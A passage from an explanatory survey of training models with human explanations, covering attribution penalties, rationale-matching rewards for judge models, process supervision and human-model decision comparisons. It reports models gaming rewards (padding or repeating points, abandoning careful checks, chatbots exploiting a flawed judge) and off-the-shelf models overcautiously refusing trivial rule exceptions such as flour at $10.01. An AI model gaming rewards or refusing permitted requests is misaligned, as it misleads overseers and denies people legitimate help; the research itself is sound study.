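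Herrewijnen and colleagues suspect that the penalty acts as noise that prevents overfitting. To check, they shuffled the labels so that models could fit them only by memorizing individual examples. Models trained only on labels soon began to do so, while models trained with either kind of highlight did not.

Human highlights did prove better when the training data contained a strong shortcut. The researchers took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in some of them, so that sentences in positive reviews ended in exclamation marks and sentences in negative ones in question marks. They then tested BERT on ordinary reviews and on reviews with the pattern reversed. These are the F1 scores for the squared-difference penalty:

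| Reviews with the shortcut | Test reviews | Label-only | Random words | Human highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| | Reversed | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | Ordinary | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | Ordinary | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| | Reversed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

With the shortcut in 75% of the training reviews, human highlights raised the score on ordinary reviews from 0.55 to 0.83, which is strong evidence that the choice of highlighted words mattered. But when the punctuation indicated the wrong label, the model still followed it almost every time. It had learned to use the words when the punctuation gave no clue. DeBERTa relied less on the shortcut, and with another version of the penalty it scored 0.37 on the reversed reviews, compared with 0.20 for random words and 0.05 for label-only training.

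The same experiment also shows that an unchanged attribution map doesn't prove that a model works as it did before. Herrewijnen and colleagues scored SHAP's map as Ferreira and colleagues scored theirs, but on a scale from 0 to 1. Its agreement with the human highlights was 0.54 after label-only training and 0.55 after training with the highlights, even though the model trained with highlights did far better on ordinary reviews.

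### Gains in new domains

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested whether the benefits hold across tasks and models. The researchers trained four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets, with a penalty on attention in the last layer. For two of the datasets, people had highlighted words to explain the labels. For the others, the researchers reused word-level annotations from other tasks, such as marks showing which part of a sentence is an argument.

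The penalty raised the average score in 6 to 8 of the 14 versions, depending on the model. The most useful gain was in detecting arguments on topics absent from the training data, where BERT's F1 rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, almost matching the 0.81 that label-only training gave on familiar topics. The other three models did 3% to 7% worse with highlights on the same unfamiliar topics. In hate speech detection, ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT, improved by 22%. The study did not test random highlights for comparison, so these gains may not all come from which words people marked.

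The researchers found no significant relationship between a dataset's sufficiency (how far the marked words alone are enough for an ordinary model) and its gain from the penalty. They had hoped sufficiency would predict where highlights help, because words that are enough on their own should make good training material. For individual examples the relationship was sometimes reversed, and BERT was more often right when its confidence depended on the unmarked words.

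Sufficiency compares the highlight with the whole text, so it also depends on the unmarked words. If a shortcut in those words makes the model more confident of the right label, sufficiency gets worse even when the highlight is excellent. The researchers suggest renaming the measure "contextual impact". Developers shouldn't use it to decide which highlights are worth training on.

### Penalties against altered inputs

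None of these text studies compares an attribution penalty with altered inputs, and the sharpest comparison uses images. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and trained models to recognize the garment. They planted one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the corner, a type of background that went with each garment, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the garment in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures, but only by chance at test time.

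Instead of collecting human highlights, the researchers had a program mark the outline of each garment, which is presumably what a person would mark. They used the outlines in four ways. Two penalized the model's gradient attribution map, one for showing influence outside the garment and the other for not matching its shape. The other two altered the inputs. One trained the model on the garment alone, and the other trained it to be unsure when the garment was missing.

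The attribution penalties raised the share of the map that fell inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average, with smaller gains in agreement. A developer who judged the methods by their attribution maps would therefore have chosen the one that improved accuracy less.

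To see what the models relied on, the researchers also showed them the garment without the shortcut, and the shortcut without the garment. Training on the garment alone most reliably shifted the models toward relying on the garment. It worked best for the corner square and for backgrounds that matched the garment most of the time, because isolating the garment removes both. It worked less well for the tint, which remains on the isolated garment. The model trained to be unsure without the garment rarely became more accurate.

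Faithfulness scores didn't identify the better models either. When the background shortcut was strongest, training on the garment alone improved accuracy and reliance on the garment, but faithfulness fell for all six kinds of attribution map tested. This can happen because a map that highlights the shortcut is faithful if the model relies on the shortcut.

The reported gains are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the λ for each method that gave the best accuracy when the shortcut stopped working. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut couldn't choose λ this way. Without a planted shortcut, none of the methods helped noticeably.

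### Whether this carries over to text

The weakness of attribution penalties probably carries over from images to text. Ferreira and colleagues found the same pattern in film reviews, where the trained map improved and the others did not change. But the size of the effect may differ. In the punctuation experiment, an attention penalty raised F1 on ordinary reviews by 0.28, far more than penalties raised accuracy in the image study. BERT had already learned a lot about words before this training, and may have needed little further training to use that knowledge.

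The effect of training on the marked words alone is harder to predict in text. It should work well for shortcuts outside the highlight, such as the punctuation, but it can't remove a shortcut that people mark themselves. In the example of the woman selling bamboo sticks, a person explaining "contradiction" might well mark "not taking money", and a copy with only those words would still contain the shortcut "not". The marked words can also be too few to answer from. In the baker example, they cover the eggs she bought, broke and needs, but leave out the question.

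Tao and Shokri, who also worked with images, offer evidence that marked regions can help more than the clothing experiment suggests. They agree that attribution penalties fail, and give a second reason besides unreliable maps. The label loss and the penalty may pull the model's parameters in opposite directions and partly cancel each other out.

Their method therefore alternates between two steps. The first is ordinary training on labels. In the second, the model processes a copy of the picture that shows only the marked region, and training adjusts a single added layer so that the full picture's internal features resemble the copy's. The rest of the network stays fixed during this step, so the two goals don't cause conflicting changes to the same parameters.

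In one experiment, small networks learned to tell foxes from cats in simple drawings. The foxes had triangular heads and the cats had round ones. The marked region covered the tip of the triangle or part of the curve. The researchers then tested the networks on plain triangles and circles, which a network can sort only if it learned to use the shape of the head. They averaged the results over 30 networks.

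| Training drawings | Label-only | Gradient penalty | Alternating method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58.7% | 61.6% | 77.2% |
| 100 | 62.3% | 60.6% | 81.3% |
| 500 | 76.4% | 79.5% | 89.0% |
| 1,000 | 84.6% | 82.2% | 91.6% |

These gains are much larger than 4.8 points, and the test shows that the networks learned the intended rule. But the tasks had only two classes and very little training data, and the advantage shrank as the data grew. With 1,000 drawings, only a tenth of them foxes, the alternating method did no better than label-only training. Tao and Shokri leave language models to future work, for which they propose marking the important words in a prompt and adding a layer to each attention block.

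Tao and Shokri put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and of a marked region at 3.6 cents, so an example with both costs four times as much as one with a label alone. By their estimate, the method needs between a third and a tenth as many examples as training on labels alone. It saves money only when it needs fewer than a quarter as many.

A developer who already has highlights for a text dataset can settle much of this by training four models: one on labels only, one with the penalty and human highlights, one with the penalty and random words, and one with added copies of the texts that contain only the marked words. The test set should include cases in which a suspected shortcut points to the wrong answer. Without such cases, BERT would have seemed to stop relying on the shortcut, because its score on ordinary reviews rose from 0.55 to 0.83.

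## Rewarding a model for giving the reasons people give

Developers can also use human reasons in reinforcement learning by rewarding a model when the reasons it writes agree with the ones people gave. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train models that judge which of two chatbot responses is better. Most of the researchers work on the Qwen team at Alibaba, a Chinese technology company.

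A model that makes such judgments is called a reward model. For tasks such as writing a poem, where a program can't check the answer, developers train a reward model on people's preferences and then use its verdicts to train a chatbot. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A generative reward model writes reasons before its verdict, so developers can reward the reasons as well as the verdict.

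The verdict alone is weak evidence of how well such a model judges. There are only two possible verdicts, so random guessing would be right half the time. A reward model can also rely on a shortcut, such as choosing the response with more bullet points, and a chatbot trained with that reward model would then learn to write bullet points.

### Turning comments into a checklist

The human reasons came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people compare pairs of responses and comment on them. In one example, a user wants ads of up to 100 characters for "Tips", with the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. People preferred response B. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split the comments into single points:

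1. Response A never mentions the name "Tips".
2. Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
3. Response A's ads are longer than 100 characters.
4. Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

The researchers instructed GPT-5 to keep specific problems that could be verified in the responses, merge duplicates, and drop vague, neutral or conflicting remarks. They read 93 of the resulting lists and judged them faithful to the comments. They kept examples with three to seven points and built a test set of 1,000, split equally among general conversation, code, science and multilingual requests.

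These rules discard some useful information. Several people may comment on the same pair, and dropping their conflicting remarks hides the disagreement. The lists also contain only faults, so a model that gives a sound reason for liking B gets credit only if the reason also identifies a fault in A.

### Matching reasons one to one

Before giving its verdict, the model lists its reasons in order of importance. A second language model then finds the best match among these reasons for each human reason and scores the match from 0 to 1. A complaint that doesn't locate the fault, such as "A is illogical", scores 0. Each of the model's reasons can match only one human reason. Without this rule, "A ignores the instructions" might earn credit for both the missing name and the excess length.

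Wang and colleagues call the resulting measure rationale consistency:

rationale consistency = sum of match scores / number of human reasons

They average this over all examples. It is a form of recall, the share of human reasons that the model's list recovers.

They tested 19 models, limiting each to a fixed number of reasons, such as five. For the "Tips" ads, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose response B. The larger model, o3, gave reasons that matched points 1, 3 and 4, for a score of 0.75. o3-mini wrote that B labels its ads "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates its options clearly. None of these reasons is on the human list, so it scored 0. It apparently relied on B's heading about the limit and didn't check the length of A's ads.

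Across the whole test set, the two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models' consistency scores were only about 0.4. Wang and colleagues conclude that models still judge quite differently from people. But a score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one person's reasons another person would give. In the LiveNLI study, people sometimes chose the same label for clearly different reasons.

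The researchers also replaced the matching model, a version of Qwen3, with DeepSeek-R1, and the scores barely changed. The measure therefore doesn't depend much on which of these models does the matching, although both could make the same mistakes.

### The reward formula

Rationale consistency ignores the order of the model's reasons. For training, Wang and colleagues used average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. The precision at a given rank is the share of reasons up to that rank that match a human reason:

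average precision = sum of the precision at each matching reason's rank / number of human reasons

Suppose people gave four reasons, and the model's first, third and fourth reasons match three of them.

| Rank of the model's reason | Matches a human reason | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1 |
| 2 | No | Not counted |
| 3 | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | Yes | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The recall is 3/4, or 0.75. The average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4, or 0.60. It would be 0.75 if the three matching reasons came first, and 0.36 if they came third, fourth and fifth.

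The last step multiplies this by the outcome reward, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

reward = average precision × outcome reward

The model in the example gets 0.60 if its verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right verdict with no matching reasons also gets 0.

The combined reward can teach the model something even when all its verdicts are right. Training compares a group of outputs for each example, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and each group here has eight. If all eight verdicts are right, an outcome reward gives them the same score, and the model learns nothing from the example. The combined reward still gives higher scores to outputs with better reasons.

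The formula has a loophole, because useless reasons at the end of a list don't lower the score. If the model in the example adds five more guesses and the last one matches the remaining human reason, its average precision rises from 0.60 to 0.72. The researchers fixed the length of the list when testing models but not during training. Developers who use this reward should probably limit its length in training too.

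### What training did to the reasons

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, using the combined reward. For comparison, they trained the same models with the outcome reward alone.

| | Before training | Outcome reward only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency on creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
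| Reasons that praise one response without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Models trained with only the outcome reward gave worse reasons than before training. Wang and colleagues explain that careful checking takes effort and hardly affects this reward, so the model stops doing it. Models earned nearly the same outcome reward under both kinds of training, so their verdicts alone would not have revealed the difference in their reasons.

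In one case from the paper, a user wanted a list of moves for a character in the game *Streets of Rage*. One response had three faults on the human list: it called the setting "streets of anger", formatted its lists inconsistently and left out a section on unique abilities. Before training, the model mentioned only the missing section. After outcome-only training, it mentioned none of the faults, and after training with the combined reward, it mentioned all three.

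The rise from 0.251 to 0.372 is weaker evidence than it looks, because training rewarded the model for matching lists made from HelpSteer3 comments, and the test counts matches with lists made in the same way from the same dataset. The result for one-sided praise has a similar weakness. The lists contain only faults, so a reason that merely praises a response would rarely earn a reward.

The creative writing test is more independent, because other people wrote the comments and the models had not trained on them. On 207 examples, the combined reward raised rationale consistency by only 0.014 over the untrained model. Its main benefit was preventing the drop to 0.168 seen with outcome-only training. That drop is the more convincing result, because outcome-only training did not target rationale consistency in either direction.

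Accuracy also improved on other benchmarks, which don't score reasons. On JudgeBench, a difficult test for models that judge responses, the larger model scored 75.7% after outcome-only training and 82.0% with the combined reward. The smaller model went from 70.0% to 79.1%. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge notices subtle errors and resists differences in style, the gains were 2.2 and 3.1 points.

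The researchers then used the larger reward models to train chatbots. In creative writing, the chatbot trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1%, and the one trained with the outcome-only judge scored 62.0%. On hard general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding only the reasons, but the model gave verdicts that contradicted them, since it wasn't rewarded for getting the verdict right. Learning to list human reasons evidently doesn't ensure that the verdict follows from them. Multiplying the reward for reasons by the outcome reward makes good reasons and right verdicts occur together, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons cause the verdict.

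### A misleading name for the problem

The paper calls a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means that a model with goals its developers don't want behaves well during training to keep them from changing those goals. Nothing in these experiments shows such a strategy. A judge that has learned to prefer tidy formatting isn't hiding anything, and o3-mini gave formatting as a reason.

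Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, call the same problem "spurious correctness", a term that fits the evidence better. Even this term can be too strong when a model's reasons merely differ from the annotators'.

### Other versions of the reward

Lai and colleagues give a reward of 1 only if the verdict is right and a second model classifies the reasons as capturing the main points of a reference explanation. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3 it merged people's comments, and for the other datasets it explained a label it was given.

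Outcome-only training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons on HelpSteer3 from 40.0% to 46.9%, while training with the stricter reward lowered it to 29.2%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, outcome-only training lowered the share slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so it doesn't always make the reasons worse. Gemini 3 Pro, which also judged the reasons in these tests, had the lowest error rate of all the models, 5.6%. This is unsurprising because it was compared with its own references.

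*R-Align* also offers the best evidence that a judge's reasons matter in practice. Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, were about equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.1% and 74.7%. But RRM-32B gave wrong reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. When each was used as the judge to train a chatbot, the chatbot's reward kept rising, but its actual performance kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

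Across the reward models compared, the share of examples with both a right verdict and right reasons correlated with the chatbot's later performance at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Accuracy alone correlated with it at 0.22 to 0.38. The comparison covers only a handful of reward models, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, another Alibaba team (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus for good reasons instead of multiplying. Every right verdict earns a reward of 1, plus the bonus if the model's main points overlap enough with a person's. The table compares the rewards for the earlier example, with the bonus set to 1, assuming that the model listed only four reasons and that the judge in *R-Align* would accept them.

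| Model's output | Outcome only | Multiplied | Both required | Bonus added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, three of four human reasons | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 2 |
| Right verdict, no human reasons | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict, three of four human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong verdict, no human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward multiplies the verdict score by a score for matching human reasons, a right verdict without human reasons gets no more reward than a wrong one. A model that rarely matches human reasons early in training therefore learns little about which verdicts are right. Adding the reasons score as a bonus instead avoids this problem, but it still rewards lucky guesses.

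The bonus raised the average score on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives 64.8%, but its individual scores average 63.4%.) When the researchers also gave the bonus to wrong verdicts, the average fell to 62.8%.

The researchers also describe how models exploited the bonus. When the bonus depended only on recall, the model listed far too many points. When it also depended on precision, the model learned to repeat the same point during long training runs, so the researchers told the scoring model to check for repetition first.

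### An outside test

*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the multiplied reward in its own training setup. The multiplied reward did no better than an outcome reward on average over seven benchmarks. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 65.9% with either reward, and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model scored 66.6% with the multiplied reward and 67.4% with the outcome reward. Chatbots trained with the resulting Gemma judges did about equally well.

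The comparison was unequal, however, because the multiplied reward could use only the 12,000 pairs with human comments, while the outcome reward used all 60,000. Matching the outcome reward with a fifth of the pairs could be a good result. But most preference data come without reasons, so the multiplied reward can't use them.

Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on the human comments to write checklists for the other 48,000 pairs. Their system uses these checklists to score the judge's reasons and to help the judge revise its work when all its verdicts on an example are wrong. The judge reached 69.2% with Qwen3 and 70.3% with Gemma 3. Without the reward for good reasons, the Gemma model's scores fell on six of the seven benchmarks. Human reasons seem useful even when only a fifth of the examples have them, though for the rest the judge learns from a model's prediction of what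 people would have said.

### Supervising the steps of a solution

The idea of rewarding more than the final answer comes from work on mathematics. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, while process supervision scores each step. Suppose the baker's cake needed 25 eggs. A model that calculated 3 × 8 as 27 would still reach the right answer, "no". Outcome supervision would give this solution full marks, but process supervision would mark the first step wrong.

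Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in an early comparison, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, that reward models trained only on final answers closely approximated process feedback, which judges each reasoning step. They expected the two to agree more in mathematics than in other domains, because a wrong step in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer.

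Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that process supervision had a clear advantage on harder problems. They trained reward models on identical sets of solutions, up to 200 per problem, and changed only the kind of supervision. A larger reward model judged the individual steps. Process supervision did better with every amount of data. In their main experiments, it helped solve 78% of the test problems, according to *FindTheFlaws* (2025). *FindTheFlaws* also asks whether the method would work in medicine or law, where errors are less clear-cut.

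Later work has found practical difficulties. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) explains that labels for every step are hard to obtain. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) criticize existing process reward models for treating steps in isolation or failing to connect them to the outcome. A step such as "$12 / 3 = $4 per box" is correct arithmetic but doesn't help to count the baker's eggs.

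In process supervision, people label each step by whether it is correct, even if no person would have taken it, whereas rationale consistency in Wang and colleagues' method rewards a reason only if people gave it. A model could therefore do well under process supervision with a valid proof that is nothing like one a person would write.

### The case against human examples

*DeepSeek-R1* (*Nature*, 2025) makes the opposing case. Before reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a model on worked examples. DeepSeek skipped this stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero because its researchers suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit what the model explored. They also avoided outcome and process reward models for mathematics, coding and logic because they had found that models learn to exploit them in large training runs.

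Training raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%, well above the average human competitor's accuracy. The model also learned to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

This shows that a model can become very good at mathematics without a separate stage of training on human solutions. It doesn't show that such solutions would have held the model back, which is the paper's hypothesis. A direct test would be to fine-tune one of two copies of the same model on human solutions, then give both the same reinforcement learning. R1-Zero also had some human influence from the start, since its base model had already learned from a large amount of human writing.

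The paper has some evidence that making reasoning easier for people to follow can reduce accuracy. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution. When the researchers rewarded a later model for staying in one language, its reasoning became easier to read, but its performance fell slightly. They accepted this drop in the final model, DeepSeek-R1, and began its training with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking.

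DeepSeek did use reward models for requests without a checkable answer. It trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses that another DeepSeek model, rather than people, had compared. The researchers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because the model learned to exploit these rewards when trained on them for longer. They used human annotation where they had no reliable reward.

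### Checkable answers and matters of judgment

Mathematics suits DeepSeek's approach because a right answer is good evidence of sound reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, models almost never used flawed reasoning to reach a right answer on 500 mathematics problems. But when models compared pairs of responses, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its right verdicts and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%. A small model from the family trained to reason before judging in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did so for 44%.

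The contrast is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. In the mathematics test, "flawed" meant that a solution was invalid. In the comparison test, it meant that the model's main points didn't overlap enough with a person's, so some reasons counted as flawed may be good ones that the person didn't mention.

Rewarding human reasons also helps mostly on tasks of judgment. On RM-Bench, Wang and colleagues' combined reward raised their larger model's accuracy on chat from 68.7% to 74.9%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed near 96%. With Lai and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judges, switching from an outcome reward to the stricter one raised the chatbot's score on a set of everyday requests from 88.1% to 92.6%. On the 2024 mathematics competition, the chatbot scored 75.5% with the outcome reward and 76.5% with the stricter one, both slightly lower than before RLHF.

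JudgeBench fits this pattern less well, because the combined reward helped there too, even though it covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, where one response can be objectively right. This is probably because a judge chooses between only two responses, so it can often guess correctly. The number of possible answers may matter more than whether anyone can check them. If so, an outcome reward should also be weak for yes-or-no questions such as the baker's, even though a program could check the answer.

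DeepSeek's objection does apply to judgment when a model finds something that people missed. Suppose the model in the worked example adds a real error that no annotator mentioned and puts it first. Its three matching reasons move down to ranks 2, 4 and 5, and its average precision falls from 0.60 to 0.40. This is the right result if the goal is to predict what these annotators would say, but if the goal is to find errors, the reward teaches the model to put such an error last or leave it out. Developers could reduce this problem by having people review a sample of the unmatched reasons and add the valid ones to the checklists.

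## Comparing model decisions with human decisions

A developer who wants a model to judge as people do can start by giving the model and people the same cases and comparing their decisions. Accuracy is a poor score for this because it is measured against the majority's answer and doesn't reflect how many people disagreed.

### Rates and distributions

Some questions, such as whether to make an exception to a rule, have no correct answer. For these, researchers can compare how often people and the model refuse. In this invented example, a shop accepts returns for 30 days, and customers ask to return goods after that. The mean gap is the average absolute difference between the model's refusal rate and the human rate, in percentage points.

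| | 31 days | 40 days | 90 days | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 50% | 95% | |
| Model A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 45 |
| Model B | 55% | 55% | 55% | 27 |
| Model C | 30% | 45% | 85% | 8 |

Model B refuses 55% of requests overall, the same rate as people, but its decisions don't depend on how late the customer is. Comparing only the overall rates would have hidden this. Even the mean gap is misleading, because it makes Model B look much better than Model A when the only difference between them is that Model B refuses less often.

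The human rates are also estimates. If 50 people answer each question and opinion is evenly split, the standard error of each rate is about 7 points. A model that refused exactly as often as the whole population would still show an average gap of 5 or 6 points, so a gap of zero isn't a realistic target.

For questions with more than two answers, researchers often use the KL divergence, the measure behind the earlier comparison of human and model-written explanations:

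KL divergence = sum over all answers of p × log(p / q)

Here p is the share of people who gave an answer and q is the model's probability for it. Suppose people split 60% "entailment", 30% "neutral" and 10% "contradiction". A model with probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5% has a divergence of 0.10, and a model with 98%, 1% and 1% has a divergence of 0.96. Both models give the majority's answer the highest probability, so they would score the same on accuracy.

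The KL divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some people gave approaches zero, so a few overconfident predictions can dominate an average. Half the sum of the absolute differences is less sensitive to such predictions, and gives 0.20 and 0.38 here. For a yes-or-no question, it equals the gap between the model's and people's rates of answering yes.

### Making the same mistakes

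When questions do have right answers, researchers can check whether people and a model fail on the same ones. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares people with image-recognition networks, measures this error consistency with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose each gets 80 of 100 questions right. If their errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be right on 64 questions and both to be wrong on 4, for an expected agreement of 0.68. If they are instead both right on 72 and both wrong on 12, their observed agreement is 0.84, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

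Researchers can also estimate chance by simulation. For each model it tests on questions about pictures, *HumanVQA* (2026) creates 100 artificial responders, each of which has the same accuracy as the model but makes errors on randomly chosen questions.

A kappa of 1 would mean identical error patterns, but pairs of people don't reach that either. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and vision models group shapes, kappa averaged 0.489 across the 45 pairs among ten people (range 0.150 to 0.812). *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and vision models and concludes that their behavior still differs a lot. Such values are easier to interpret when compared with the agreement between people on the same pictures.

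Kappa corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, but accuracy still limits how high kappa can be. If a model is right 95% of the time and a person 80%, they must disagree on at least 15% of the questions, so kappa can't exceed 0.35. If the model is always right, kappa is zero, because the model makes no errors that could overlap with the person's. A low kappa may therefore mean only that the test is too easy for the model.

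Kappa also doesn't reflect which wrong answer each solver gave. For 47 + 38, the pupil who never carries wrote 75 and the model that shared her method wrote 76. Kappa would count this as agreement because both answers are wrong. For multiple-choice questions or sums, researchers should also count how often the wrong answers match.

### Believable conclusions

Psychologists have studied one human error pattern for decades. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the content effect as people's tendency to accept inferences whose conclusions fit their beliefs and reject those whose conclusions don't, regardless of logic. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so validity and believability can come apart:

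| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds lay eggs. Penguins are birds. So penguins lay eggs. | All birds can fly. Penguins are birds. So penguins can fly. |
| Invalid | All birds lay eggs. Penguins lay eggs. So penguins are birds. | All birds lay eggs. Crocodiles lay eggs. So crocodiles are birds. |

People find the top left and bottom right arguments easy, because logic and belief lead to the same answer. They make more mistakes on the other two.

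Suppose one solver accepts 90% of the valid believable arguments, 60% of the valid unbelievable ones, 60% of the invalid believable ones and 10% of the invalid unbelievable ones. Another accepts 70% of all valid arguments and 30% of all invalid ones. Both are 70% accurate, but believability raises the first solver's acceptance rate by an average of 40 points and has no effect on the second's.

A 2026 competition used 960 such arguments, divided evenly among the four types. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, the organizers divided each system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so a system's score equaled its accuracy only if believability didn't influence its answers.

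Language models show the effect too. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reviews studies that found it in arguments like those above, in several other forms of inference, and in the Wason selection task, in which the solver chooses which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most of the evidence is from 2024 and 2025 models, and stronger models may show less of the effect.

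Models and humans can show the same pattern of errors for different reasons. "Penguins are birds" is a much more likely sentence than "crocodiles are birds", and a model trained to predict text might favor it for that reason alone. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), another entry in the competition, cites work by Kim and colleagues, which found that models learn a content-independent way of reasoning but that it is entangled with their world knowledge.

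That entry avoids the problem by having a language model translate each argument into logical formulas and a theorem prover check whether it is valid. This suits a developer who wants correct logic, but one who wants to predict people's mistakes should keep the content effect and make sure it is about as strong as it is in people.

### Exceptions to a rule

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether human explanations bring a model's decisions closer to people's. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and a reason to break it. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and has said not to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs more. They used six prices for the flour, from $25 down to $10.01.

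In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered online. Each saw every scenario once, at a randomly chosen level, so about 50 people judged each of the 60 combinations of scenario and level. They answered yes or no and then explained why. Unlike the e-SNLI annotators, they explained their own decisions, although still after making them.

People's decisions depended on how serious the exception was. When the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% bought it. When a pizza chain delivered only within 10 miles, 90.6% refused a customer 25 miles away, but 59.6% accepted one 10.01 miles away.

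The 13 untrained models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, refused in almost every case. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60 combinations, and Google's, the most flexible, in 48. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step reduced its mean gap with people only from 45.3 to 40.6 points. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it refused to buy flour for $10.01 because the friend might be upset about going over budget.

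The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, training a separate copy for each scenario. In label-only training, the target was "Yes" or "No". In explanation training, the person's explanation followed that word, for a total of about 18 words. This is label-first training, with much shorter explanations than in the Chinese study. The table shows the mean gap from human refusal rates, in percentage points:

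| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Labels only | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Labels and explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Labels and explanations, tested on new scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Training brought both models' decisions much closer to human decisions, even on scenarios they hadn't trained on. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that explanations are "critical for alignment".

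### Whether the explanations were critical

Gemini's gap was 5.7 points smaller after training on labels alone than after training on explanations. Its refusal rate differed significantly from the human rate in 20 of the 60 combinations after label-only training, compared with 32 after explanation training.

The GPT-4o result favors explanations, but the two kinds of training used different data. OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets under its usage policies. The researchers ended up with 303 labels for each of four scenarios, and 50 explanations for each of those four plus the flour scenario.

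The flour scenario can't account for most of the difference. A mean gap of 15.9 over 30 combinations totals 477 points, so even if the gap were zero at all six flour prices, the other 24 combinations would average 19.9, still well below the 29.3 for labels. The explanation-trained models also learned from only a sixth as many people, which should have put them at a disadvantage.

It is less clear that the content of the explanations made the difference, because the study had no controls with swapped explanations or filler.

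Gemini improved far more than GPT-4o, although both were trained on the same number of labels per scenario. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that a larger number of labels can make up for missing explanations, as with Gemini, but the difference more likely comes from the models themselves or from how the two companies' platforms train them.

The gains over the untrained models are also somewhat inflated. The researchers mostly ran untrained models at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, but let the trained models vary their answers. If 60% of people refuse, a model that always gives the same answer will differ from the human refusal rate by at least 40 points. When the researchers ran the trained models at zero too, they still refused much less often than the untrained ones, so the temperature setting explains only part of the improvement.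 The setting doesn't affect the comparison between labels and explanations.

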